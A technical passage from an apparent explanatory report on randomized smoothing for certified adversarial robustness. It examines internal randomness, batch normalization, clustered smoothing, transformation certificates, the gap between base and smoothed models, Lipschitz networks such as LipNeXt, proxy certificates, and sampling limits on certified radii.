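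The distribution of w may depend on z, as it does in networks that compute a probability distribution from the input and then sample from it. Cohen and colleagues handle random classifiers the same way. Their proof uses only the probability that f returns a given class at z.

However, x and ε must affect the distribution of the output only through their sum, z. Suppose a program resets its random number generator before each draw, so that w is the same vector as ε. The extractor could then subtract w from z to recover x exactly and return any function of x, including one that changes abruptly. A more realistic example is a program that derives its dropout choices from a checksum of the clean image so that repeated queries give the same answer. With the dropout choices fixed, g changes gradually, but altering a single pixel changes the checksum, and the system switches to a different g.

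The certificate also applies only to the distribution of w used during certification. Suppose half of all dropout choices give a classifier that returns class A on practically every noisy copy, and the other half give one that returns it on 80%. With a fresh choice for each copy, p_A is 0.9 and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64. A system that keeps a single choice made at installation may have a p_A of 0.8, which gives a certified radius of only 0.42. Practitioners usually switch dropout off after training, which also changes the function that smoothing averages.

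### Extractors that use the rest of the batch

Networks usually process inputs in batches, and some layers mix information between inputs in the same batch. The most common is batch normalization, which subtracts the batch's mean from each internal value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. After training, it normally uses stored averages instead, so each output depends only on its own input. If it still uses the current batch's statistics, the theorem no longer applies to each input separately.

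An attacker who controls some of the other inputs in the batch can change the features of x without changing x itself. No certified radius around x protects against this. If nobody can manipulate the other inputs and they come from a fixed distribution, they are another source of internal randomness.

A convenient way to estimate g is to fill the batch with n noisy copies of the same x, but a perturbation δ then moves all of them. If we treat the batch as one input with nd coordinates, its perturbation is δ repeated n times, which has length √n‖δ‖. The Lipschitz constant with respect to δ is therefore √n × 0.80/σ, and every certified radius shrinks by a factor of √n. With 100 copies in a batch, a radius of 0.64 becomes 0.064.

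The factor of √n is exact for the worst extractor. The mean of the batch equals x plus noise of scale σ/√n, so an extractor that depends only on the mean is subject to much weaker noise than the certificate is based on. If it returns c when the first coordinate of the mean is positive and −c when it is negative, g changes at a rate of exactly √n × 0.80/σ at the boundary. A trained network need not behave this badly, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

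### When averaging a random model destroys its answer

Averaging over w is always valid, but the result may be useless. Suppose a car will either turn left at a junction or wait, and a random predictor returns one of these two paths on each run. The average of the two is a path that no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a predictor that multiplies its input by a random number. The number is near 0 with probability 0.2, near 1 with probability 0.2 and near 2 with probability 0.6. At an input of 2, the outputs cluster around 0, 2 and 4, but the average output is 2.8.

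Their method keeps the clusters apart by dividing the output space into regions, one per cluster. It runs the predictor on N noisy copies of the input. Within each region, it discards the top and bottom α fraction of the values of each output coordinate and averages the rest. It then returns one of these averages at random, each with probability equal to its cluster's share of the N outputs.

Since the smoothed output is itself random, the certificate is a probability. For each cluster, one chooses a box inside its region that contains most of the cluster's outputs. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output lies in one of the boxes, for every perturbation of length up to r. The contribution of one cluster is the sum, over s from 1 to N, of

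(s/N) × P(s of the N outputs fall in the region) × P(at most αs of those s miss the box).

The factor s/N is the chance that the method picks this cluster. If at most αs outputs miss the box, trimming removes every value outside the box's range in each coordinate, so the average of the remaining values lies inside the box.

Trimming makes a large difference. Suppose 30 outputs fall in the region and each has a 92% chance of being in the box. There is only an 8% chance that all 30 are in the box, but a 99% chance that at most six miss it. Without trimming, the average might still land in the box when some outputs miss it, but the proof can't rely on that.

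To allow for a perturbation, the theorem lowers each box's share of the outputs by the half-space bound, as center smoothing does for its ball. The region's share can rise or fall, and the theorem takes the worst combination in which the shares of all regions add up to 1. These shares are probabilities over both the noise and the predictor's internal randomness. Figueiredo and colleagues allow the distribution of this internal randomness to depend on the input, which is valid if they mean the noisy input. If it depended on the clean input, a perturbation would change the predictor itself.

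They tested the method on recordings from a driving simulator in which drivers either turned in front of an oncoming car or waited for it to pass. In the test, the oncoming car went ahead only if the smoothed predictor gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. On 200 recordings, both cars went in 2.5% of cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with trimmed averaging over all outputs. In a simulated drone flight with two safe routes around an obstacle, the controller crashed on 36 of 100 flights without smoothing, 41 with trimmed averaging and 10 with clustering. Clustering therefore led to 76% fewer crashes than trimmed averaging, though the abstract reports a reduction of 90%. The certificate covers the controller's output at a single time step, so it does not guarantee these crash rates.

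The theorem holds only if the smoothed model uses the same regions at x and x + δ, a condition given in a footnote of the paper. But the paper's algorithm builds the regions from samples around the current input. A deployed system receives x + δ without access to x, so if it forms new clusters there, it runs a different smoothed model from the certified one. Fixing the regions in advance for all inputs would avoid this, but they might then fit the clusters poorly. Figueiredo and colleagues leave regions that vary with the input to future work.

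They also note that the bound can become weaker as the number of clusters grows. This happens because the half-space argument assumes the worst perturbation for each box separately. Suppose two boxes contain 55% and 37% of the outputs. After a perturbation of length σ/4, the separate bounds are 45% and 28%, which add up to 73%, while a single bound on their combined 92% is 88%.

### Why Gaussian noise makes every extractor smooth enough

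The feature extractor f does not have to be differentiable, because the differentiability condition applies to its smoothed version g. As in the proof of the Lipschitz theorem, g(x) is the integral of f(y) p(y − x) over all y, where p is the density of the noise, so only p has to be differentiable. This matters because many networks are not differentiable. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values by zero, has a kink at zero, and a quantized network's output jumps because the network rounds its internal values to a small set of levels.

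Each derivative of the density is a polynomial in y − x multiplied by the density itself. The second derivative in a direction v of length one, for example, multiplies the density by

((y − x)·v)²/σ⁴ − 1/σ².

We can differentiate inside the integral if, for all x in a small neighbourhood, the differentiated integrand stays below a fixed function with a finite integral. It does, because a Gaussian tail shrinks faster than any polynomial grows and f(y) has length at most one. The same argument works for derivatives of every order, so g is infinitely differentiable. It requires only that f is bounded and that the integral is defined, as it is for any function a computer program can evaluate.

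The length condition therefore implies the differentiability condition, and the theorem covers ReLU and quantized extractors. For example, the simplest quantized extractor returns c on one side of a flat boundary and −c on the other. At a signed distance s from the boundary, its smoothed version is (2Φ(s/σ) − 1)c, which is a smooth function of s and equals zero at the boundary. For any extractor with unit-length outputs, the second derivative of g along any straight line has length at most 0.97/σ². This bound and the Lipschitz constant both grow as σ shrinks, so with weak noise g is still smooth but can be very steep. However, the finite average that a program computes from a fixed set of noise vectors jumps wherever f jumps on one of the noisy copies.

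We can also prove the Lipschitz bound without using derivatives at all. Subtracting the integrals for x + δ and x gives

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ∫ |p(y − x − δ) − p(y − x)| dy,

because f(y) has length at most one. The right-hand side measures how little the two noise distributions overlap. For Gaussian noise it equals 4Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 2, which never exceeds 0.80‖δ‖/σ. It is also a tighter bound for large perturbations. At ‖δ‖ = 2σ it is 1.37, compared with 1.60 from the Lipschitz constant.

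With uniform noise, g can be Lipschitz without being differentiable everywhere. Suppose the input is a single number, f returns 1 for positive inputs and −1 otherwise, and the noise is uniform between −a and a. Then g(x) is −1 up to x = −a, rises linearly to 1 at x = a and stays there. It has kinks at −a and a, but its slope is never more than 1/a.

### Boundedness is the condition that matters

Without a limit on the outputs, g can be smooth and still have no Lipschitz constant. For example, if f(x) = x² with a single input coordinate, its smoothed version is g(x) = x² + σ². This function is infinitely differentiable, but increasing x by 0.1 changes it by 0.01 at x = 0 and by 20.01 at x = 100, and the change has no upper limit as x grows.

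The network has to enforce the limit B on feature vector length that appears in the Lipschitz constant 0.80B/σ, either by dividing each vector by its own length or by shortening every vector longer than B. The length of the longest vector in a test set is not a valid choice for B, because noise or an attack might produce a longer one. For networks that return class scores, a final softmax or sigmoid layer keeps the scores between 0 and 1 (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023, *GREAT Score*).

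A few unusually long feature vectors can make the certified radii much smaller. If typical features have length 1 but a few inputs could produce features of length 50, then B is 50 and the radii are a fiftieth of what they would be with B = 1. Shortening the long vectors to length 1 restores the radii and leaves the typical features unchanged.

Sometimes the theorem's constant is larger than necessary because the feature vectors occupy only part of the unit ball. Let D be the greatest distance between any two possible feature vectors. Along any one direction in feature space, the outputs then lie in an interval of width at most D. The first section showed that the smoothed version of a quantity between 0 and 1 has a slope of at most 0.40/σ, so g has Lipschitz constant 0.40D/σ. Unit vectors that can point in any direction have D = 2, which gives the usual 0.80/σ. If an extractor ends with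 a ReLU layer and then scales its output to length one, its features have no negative entries, so any two are at most 90° apart. D is then √2 and the constant is 0.56/σ, so the Lipschitz certificate gives radii 41% larger.

It also matters whether we divide by length before or after averaging. Dividing each f(x + ε) by its length before averaging is harmless, even though the direction of a feature vector can change suddenly near zero, because f doesn't have to be continuous. But dividing the average g(x) by its length can undo the smoothing. For the extractor that returns c or −c, dividing (2Φ(s/σ) − 1)c by its length gives c on one side of the boundary and −c on the other, which is the original extractor.

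If g moves by at most m and ‖g(x)‖ is greater than m, its direction turns by at most the angle whose sine is m/‖g(x)‖. A perturbation of length 0.1σ moves g by at most 0.08. If ‖g(x)‖ is 0.91, the direction turns by at most 5°, but if ‖g(x)‖ is 0.1, it could turn by 53°. If ‖g(x)‖ is below 0.08, the bound on movement alone doesn't rule out a complete reversal. A short average g(x) means the noisy copies have very different features, so the guarantee for the rescaled vector is weakest where the features vary most under noise.

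Nearest-prototype classification avoids this problem if all prototypes have the same length. The nearest prototype is then the prototype c with the largest dot product g(x)·c. Rescaling g(x) multiplies all these products by the same positive number, so the decision and its certified radius stay the same. If the prototypes have different lengths, rescaling can change which one is nearest, and the radius computed for g no longer applies.

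### Image transformations: where differentiability is a real condition

Some attacks change every pixel in a coordinated way, such as by brightening, blurring or rotating the image. These changes are far too large for a certificate based on pixel noise. For example, adding 0.4 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 155. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) report in *TSS* that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

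Their method applies the noise to the parameters of the transformation. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a transformation with parameter α, such as the amount of brightening. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier f on φ(x, ε) for many random parameters ε and averages the class probabilities. If an attacker submits φ(x, α) instead of x, f receives φ(φ(x, α), ε), an image transformed twice. With pixel noise, the attacker's perturbation δ only shifts the noise, because (x + δ) + ε = x + (δ + ε). For other transformations, we have to show that the two steps combine into one.

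Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if, for each attack α, there is a function γ on the parameters such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(β))

for every image x and parameter β. The attack then changes only the distribution of the noise, from that of ε to that of γ(ε), and the Neyman–Pearson argument applies to these two distributions. It compares their densities, and this is where differentiability matters. The density of γ(ε) at γ(β) is the density of ε at β divided by the factor by which γ stretches small volumes around β. The definition therefore requires γ to be continuously differentiable, to send different parameters to different values, and to have a stretching factor that is never zero. If γ sent every β to the same value, for example, all the probability would sit at a single point and there would be no density to compare.

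Changes of brightness and contrast satisfy the definition. The transformation adds b to every pixel and multiplies the result by eᵏ. Applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂),

which is a single transformation with parameters k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. These depend smoothly on k₂ and b₂, and the stretching factor is e^(−k₁), which is never zero. The identity fails if the program cuts off pixel values above 1 between the two steps. A pixel at 0.9 that gains 0.2 and then loses 0.2 would end at 0.8.

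Li and colleagues count a sideways image shift as resolvable if it fills the empty edge with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels, but not if it fills the edge with black. With either type, however, two shifts in a row don't always equal a single shift. Moving an image five pixels right and then five left loses five columns, which are replaced by mirrored or black pixels. Shifts do combine exactly if the lost columns wrap around to the opposite edge. For black edges, Li and colleagues suggest checking every possible shift, since there are finitely many, and this would also work for mirrored edges.

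Rotation fails the definition because of interpolation. The pixels of a rotated image do not line up with the original grid, so the program computes each new value as a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels. This blurs the image slightly, and a second rotation blurs it again. For example, moving a single bright pixel of value 1 along a row by half a pixel gives two pixels of 0.5, and another half-pixel move gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas a single move by one whole pixel keeps the value 1 intact. In the same way, two rotations by 15° do not give the same image as one rotation by 30°, so there is no function γ, differentiable or otherwise. The classifier's votes on images rotated once therefore do not bound its votes on images rotated twice.

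Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, in *General Lipschitz*, meet the same obstacle in a Lipschitz proof. They bound how fast the smoothed classifier changes with the attack's parameters, which requires a density over images that is continuously differentiable in those parameters. Noise on a single parameter produces only images along one curve in pixel space, so their distribution has no such density. They add Gaussian pixel noise to create one, then shrink that noise to zero. For a resolvable transformation, the attack moves the image along its own curve, and the rate of change converges to a limit they can calculate. If the transformation is not resolvable, the attack can move the image to a different curve. The distributions before and after the attack then stop overlapping as the pixel noise shrinks, and the rate of change may have no finite limit.

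For resolvable transformations, the Lipschitz approach does at least as well as the earlier method from *TSS* in most of Korzh and colleagues' comparisons. They certified 62% of 500 ImageNet images against combined changes of brightness and contrast, compared with 59% for the *TSS* method. For shifts of up to 56 pixels, they certified 49%, compared with 28%, though a certificate for shifts again depends on how the program fills the edges.

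To certify rotations, Li and colleagues go back to Gaussian pixel noise. They rotate the image by a set of closely spaced angles and compute an ordinary certified radius around each rotated image. They then prove that if the image is rotated by any angle in between, its ℓ2 distance to one of these rotated images is within the smallest radius. If the smoothed classifier gives the same answer on all of the rotated images, it gives that answer for every angle in the range.

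The proof for the angles in between needs only a limit on how fast the pixels change with the angle. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle but are not differentiable at every angle, and Li and colleagues derive the limit from the differences between neighbouring pixels. They black out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, because pixels entering from outside the frame would change abruptly.

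The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a certificate for every angle in the set. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 556 angles, and with the usual 10,000 noisy copies for each, one image would require more than five million runs of the network. The method reduces this number by sampling in small batches and moving to the next angle as soon as the radius is large enough. On ImageNet, it certified 30.4% of images against all rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

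## Is a feature extractor protected when it runs without noise?

A feature extractor that runs without noise is not protected, because the certificates described so far apply to the smoothed model g. A system that certifies g but then runs its extractor once on each incoming image, without noise, is using the base model f, which can be wrong at x and at every point near it even when g is correct and certified at x.

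### A certified input surrounded by wrong answers

The first section's example made f wrong within distance 1 of an image, but the region of wrong answers can be much larger. Take a CIFAR-10 image x, with d = 3,072, and let σ = 0.25. The noise has a length of about 13.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Suppose f returns the correct class, A, on 99% of the noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.58. Now change f to return class B everywhere within distance 12 of x. Fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁵ falls in that region, so p_A is practically unchanged. The smoothed model still returns A throughout the certified ball, but f, run without noise, returns B there. A perturbation of length 12 can change every colour value by 55 of 255 levels, so the affected region includes images that look quite different from x.

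Tests on clean images may not reveal the problem. If f returns A at x and B at every other point within distance 12, then f and g both classify the clean image correctly, but even a tiny perturbation changes f's answer. Running f on noisy copies won't reveal it either, because even if the region of wrong answers had a radius of 13, only about one noisy copy in two million would land inside it.

The same construction works for feature vectors. Let f return a unit vector c outside the ball and −c inside it, and let c and −c be the prototypes of classes A and B. The average g(x) is almost equal to c, so g assigns x to class A with a certified radius of 1.25σ, or 0.31. But without noise, the feature vector f(x) is −c, the prototype of class B.

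Real networks' errors don't form such a neat ball, but the networks have the same weakness in a less extreme form. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find, but that random noise of similar size rarely produces one. Training on noisy images may make f itself harder to attack, and Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed it as a supplement to training on adversarial examples. The certificate for g neither measures nor guarantees any such empirical improvement in f.

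When f runs on a single noisy copy of the input, it returns class A with probability p_A, and the half-space bound limits how far a perturbation can lower that probability. No such bound exists without noise. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a single noisy run still returns A at least about 91% of the time after a perturbation of length 0.25. For a feature extractor with the same σ, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the probability of any outcome, such as the feature vector landing near a particular prototype, by at most 0.16.

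### What Feature-Space Smoothing says about the original extractor

The certificate from Xia and colleagues bounds the cosine between the outputs of two different functions, f on the clean input x and g on the perturbed input x + δ.

The theorem therefore does constrain f at the clean input, and it rules out the first version of the counterexample, in which f is wrong at x itself. If f(x) were −c while the noisy copies gave c, their average cosine with f(x) would be −1 and the method would certify nothing.

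The certificate does not rule out the second version. Let f return c at x and −c at every other point within distance 12, and suppose that 99% of the noisy copies give c and the rest give −c. The average cosine is 0.98, and at σ = 0.25 the certified radius for a cosine of 0.5 is 0.41. For every nonzero perturbation δ shorter than that, g(x + δ) stays within 60° of f(x), as certified, but f(x + δ) points in the opposite direction to f(x).

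This mixed comparison is useful to someone who replaces f with g in an existing system, where the components that use the features were built for f. The certificate limits how far g's features under attack can turn from f's features on the clean image. The comparison doesn't help someone who keeps f and runs the certificate only as a test.

### When the two models coincide

For a two-class linear classifier f, the smoothed classifier g is identical to f, so a certificate for g also holds for f. Smoothing is unnecessary here, though, because if f returns the sign of wᵀx + b, the distance from x to the boundary can be computed directly as |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖.

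With three classes, even a linear classifier can differ from its smoothed version. Let the input be a single number x, and let the scores be −x for class A, 0.1 for class B and x for class C. The classifier f returns the class with the highest score, which is B when x is between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = 0.05, f therefore returns B, but with noise of σ = 1 it returns B only 8% of the time, and the smoothed classifier g returns C.

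A linear feature extractor also equals its own average over the noise, because the noise has mean zero. But the smoothing theorem doesn't apply, because the extractor's outputs are unbounded. Scaling them to length one would bound them but make the extractor nonlinear.

A certificate for g does not necessarily carry over to f, even if f is reasonably smooth. If f has Lipschitz constant K, then f(x) and g(x) differ by at most K times the average length of the noise, or about Kσ√d. In the CIFAR-10 example with K = 1, this bound is 13.9, which is useless because unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require K to be about 0.007, and a proof that K is that small could be used to certify f directly.

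### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-bounded networks allow f to be certified directly. If the class scores have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2·L per unit of perturbation. The certified radius is therefore the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the deployed network without noise, and the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. For a feature extractor, the bound applies to the feature vector, and the nearest-prototype radius γ/L holds with f(x) in place of g(x).

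A small L is hard to prove. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but this bound is usually far too large for an ordinary network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead builds the whole network from operations that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The network's weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its internal values one position sideways, and values that leave one edge return at the other. Hu and colleagues prove that among single-channel convolutions with this wrap-around, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve all distances. The nonlinear step replaces some values with their absolute values.

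Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. An ordinary training step would leave them no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a near-rotation computed from a few terms of a series. They remove the accumulated error at the end of each pass through the data. This let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

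For comparison at the same radii, Cohen and colleagues (2019) report results for a smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at a radius of 1. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certifies a ResNet-50 from that work at a radius of 0.14 (36/255). All the results are for ImageNet, and the smoothed models use σ = 0.5.

| Model | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
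| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 0.14 | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

Smoothing is about 15 points ahead in certified accuracy at both radii, with a much older and smaller network. The two LipNeXt rows come from separately trained models, and the one trained for the larger radius loses 16 points of clean accuracy. However, LipNeXt needs one run per image, compared with 2,000 in the experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, and its certificate applies to the network the user actually runs.

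On CIFAR-10 the comparison is more favourable to LipNeXt. A version with 256 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 85.0% and certified accuracies of 73.2% at radius 0.14 and 58.8% at 0.28. For smoothing with σ = 0.5 and a network trained on noisy images, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracies of 63.4% at radius zero, 58.4% at 0.12 and 51.8% at 0.25. A smaller σ would probably do better at such small radii, so this comparison likely overstates LipNeXt's advantage.

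The gap on ImageNet may narrow as Lipschitz networks grow. On a subset of 400 classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But these results are all for classification. Encoders such as CLIP learn their features by training on pairs of images and captions, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Estimating the vote from one noise-free run

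Other methods keep the smoothed model but avoid most of the noisy runs. Laplace-bridged smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the clean input and calculates how noise would spread its output. It treats the feature extractor as linear near x, so Gaussian noise on the input becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores, and it also allows for uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It then approximates the distribution of the class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, and draws 100,000 samples from it. Finally, it replaces p_A in the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with the share of samples in which class A has the highest probability, adjusted for sampling error.

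This is much faster because each sample is a short list of numbers rather than a run of a network. On CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, it fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds for one of the networks.

However, the allowance for sampling error covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the true effect of noise on the network. The linear approximation is reasonable for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, and f's value and slope at x give little information about its behaviour that far away.

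Suppose f confidently returns class A within distance 0.01 of x, where its features are constant, and class B everywhere else. If the last layer's weights are nearly certain, almost every Dirichlet sample will favour A, and the method can report a radius of up to 1.9. This radius is wrong for both models, because g returns B at x and f returns B at a distance of 0.02.

The published results suggest that this is also a problem in practice. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.84. For CIFAR-10 networks trained only on clean images, Laplace-bridged smoothing reported that 81.1% of test images were correctly classified with at least this radius. Sampling 100,000 noisy copies of each image, also with a network trained on clean images, gave 0.8%. If both figures describe the same network, as the experimental set-up implies, nearly all of the radii reported by Laplace-bridged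 smoothing are unsupported as certificates for the smoothed version of that network.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from replacing Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution. The bound doesn't cover the error from the linear approximation, and the method doesn't subtract the bound from p_A. The proof also has a gap because it requires a Dirichlet distribution that matches both a given mean and a given covariance. Once the mean is fixed, a Dirichlet distribution has only one free parameter, so a match is generally impossible with more than two classes.

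A surrogate could keep the full guarantee if someone proved that its estimate p of p_A is never too high by more than e. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p − e) would then be valid. With p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the radius would be 1.55σ instead of 2.33σ.

### Approving inputs from one noisy run

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate, whose proven guarantee covers a population of inputs rather than each input. They collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs and run the full smoothing certificate on each. Then they run the network on one noisy copy of each image and record its score for the predicted class. They set a threshold high enough that few uncertified images score above it. At run time, the system approves an input if the score on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

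A false approval occurs when the system approves an input even though a perturbation of length up to r changes the prediction. The guarantee is that the probability of a false approval, averaged over future inputs, calibration images and noise, is at most 5% or another limit the user chooses.

This holds for perturbed inputs because approval depends on a noisy copy of the input, so the half-space bound applies to the probability of approval. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, a perturbation can raise a probability of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the threshold has to keep false approvals on the calibration images to 2.7%. The limit is 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, so at r = 0.75 it needs about 1,200 calibration images before it can approve anything. The experiments used between 200 and 500, so this version has no results at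 that radius.

On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Running the full certificate on the inputs the proxy rejected raised the approved share to 72.4%, slightly above full smoothing because it includes the false approvals.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the system approves 56% of them, the guarantee allows up to 9% of its approvals to be false. The rate can also be higher for a particular class or type of image. The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the perturbation but not the clean image. An attacker who can also choose the image could concentrate on those where the proxy fails.

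The proxy certificate doesn't protect a noise-free extractor either. Its main version still predicts by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, for a total of 51 runs instead of 2,000. A version that needs less compute uses one noisy copy for both the prediction and the approval. Its guarantee compares the prediction on a noisy, perturbed input with f's noise-free prediction on the clean input, the same mixed comparison as in Feature-Space Smoothing.

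### Uses that need the original output

Some applications, such as physical simulation, need the output to be stable and to match the original model closely. Suppose an engineer trains a network to replace a slow physics solver and feeds each predicted state back in as the next input. Smoothing the network changes the physics it has learned.

For instance, let the network compute a force sin(kx) on a particle at position x. Averaging over noise gives

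E[sin(k(x + ε))] = e^(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx).

When kσ = 0.5, smoothing weakens the force by 12% everywhere and lowers the energy barriers that the particle has to cross by the same fraction, which makes the simulation less accurate. The smoothing theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ, which is weaker than the original force's constant of k = 0.5/σ.

Smoothing distorts sudden events more. If a contact force switches on when an object touches the floor, the smoothed force has 16% of its full strength when the object is still σ above the floor. If a ball bounces left on 60% of the noisy copies and right at the same speed on the other 40%, its average velocity is a fifth of the true speed, which gives 4% of the true kinetic energy. The clustering method of Figueiredo and colleagues avoids this kind of error by averaging left and right bounces separately, though it still averages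 within each cluster. On their driving recordings, its predictions were on average 27% closer to the distribution of actual trajectories than those from a trimmed average of all outputs, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Small discrepancies also accumulate when a simulation reuses its own output. If each step adds an error of up to e and the step function has Lipschitz constant 1.1, the total error after 50 steps could be about 1,160e. A certificate for g limits the sensitivity of each step, but not the difference between g and the original model.

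A Lipschitz-bounded simulator would avoid the gap between f and g, but it can't represent a system that amplifies differences. If the true dynamics take two states that are 0.1 apart to states that are 0.2 apart, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 will get at least one of them wrong by 0.05 or more, because its two predictions can be at most 0.1 apart.

If the system must return f's own output, g can serve as a check. The system runs both and returns f's answer only when the two agree. Suppose g has certified radius R at the clean input x. For any perturbation shorter than R, g still returns g(x), so any answer the system releases must equal g(x). If f and g also agree at x, that answer equals f(x).

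For feature vectors, the system can release f's output only when it is within distance τ of g's. If the clean and perturbed inputs both pass this test, their released vectors differ by at most 2τ + 0.80‖δ‖/σ. With τ = 0.1, σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.05, the limit is 0.36. This guarantee covers f's released outputs, but the test requires all of the noisy runs, and an attacker can still make the system withhold its answer.

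## How do sampling and computer arithmetic weaken the guarantee?

The theorems so far concern exact vote shares or averages, but a program can only estimate these from a finite number of noisy copies. Estimating them introduces a small probability of error, limits the certifiable radius, and leaves some inputs without an answer. The program also rounds numbers, which the proofs do not account for.

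### Two procedures for counting votes

Cohen and colleagues use one procedure, PREDICT, to classify an input and another, CERTIFY, to compute its radius. Both take an error rate α, usually 0.001.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If that probability is at most α, it returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With two classes, the leader needs at least 67 of 100 votes, or about 51.7% of 10,000. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

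CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and return class A with that radius. Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 is the value of p_A at which A would have only probability α of winning at least this many votes. If A wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for an exact p_A of 0.99. If A wins 990 of 1,000, the radius is about 1.98σ.

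Using a separate sample to select the class keeps the error rate at α. Suppose two classes tie at exactly 50%. Each has a probability of up to α of getting enough votes by chance to push its bound above one half. If CERTIFY used the same votes to choose the class and estimate its share, a lucky count for either class would produce a false certificate, and the error rate could reach 2α. With separate samples, only the class chosen in advance can produce one. If the first sample selects the wrong class, that class will almost always get less than half the votes in the second, and CERTIFY will abstain.

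CERTIFY also abstains when the leading class has no majority. If class A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%, the formula that uses both p_A and p_B would give a radius of 0.76σ, but CERTIFY gives none. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that g misclassifies, so accuracy was only four percentage points lower than with 10,000 copies (65% compared with 69%). A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

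Each certificate can fail with probability α, so a published certified accuracy is slightly uncertain. Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. Their correction for possible failures gives at least 48.0% for those images, with 99.9% confidence. The small sample adds more uncertainty, because the accuracy on ImageNet as a whole could differ by about four percentage points either way.

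### The sampling ceiling

Even if f never errs, a finite sample can't show that p_A is 1. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore the p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n), and no certified radius can exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies:

| Noisy copies (n) | Largest radius CERTIFY can return |
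| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

These limits apply even to a model that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. The ceiling rises slowly as votes are added because the normal distribution has a thin tail. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, roughly twice the figure Cohen and colleagues give, and 5σ requires about 24 million. Reducing the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ for 100,000 copies.

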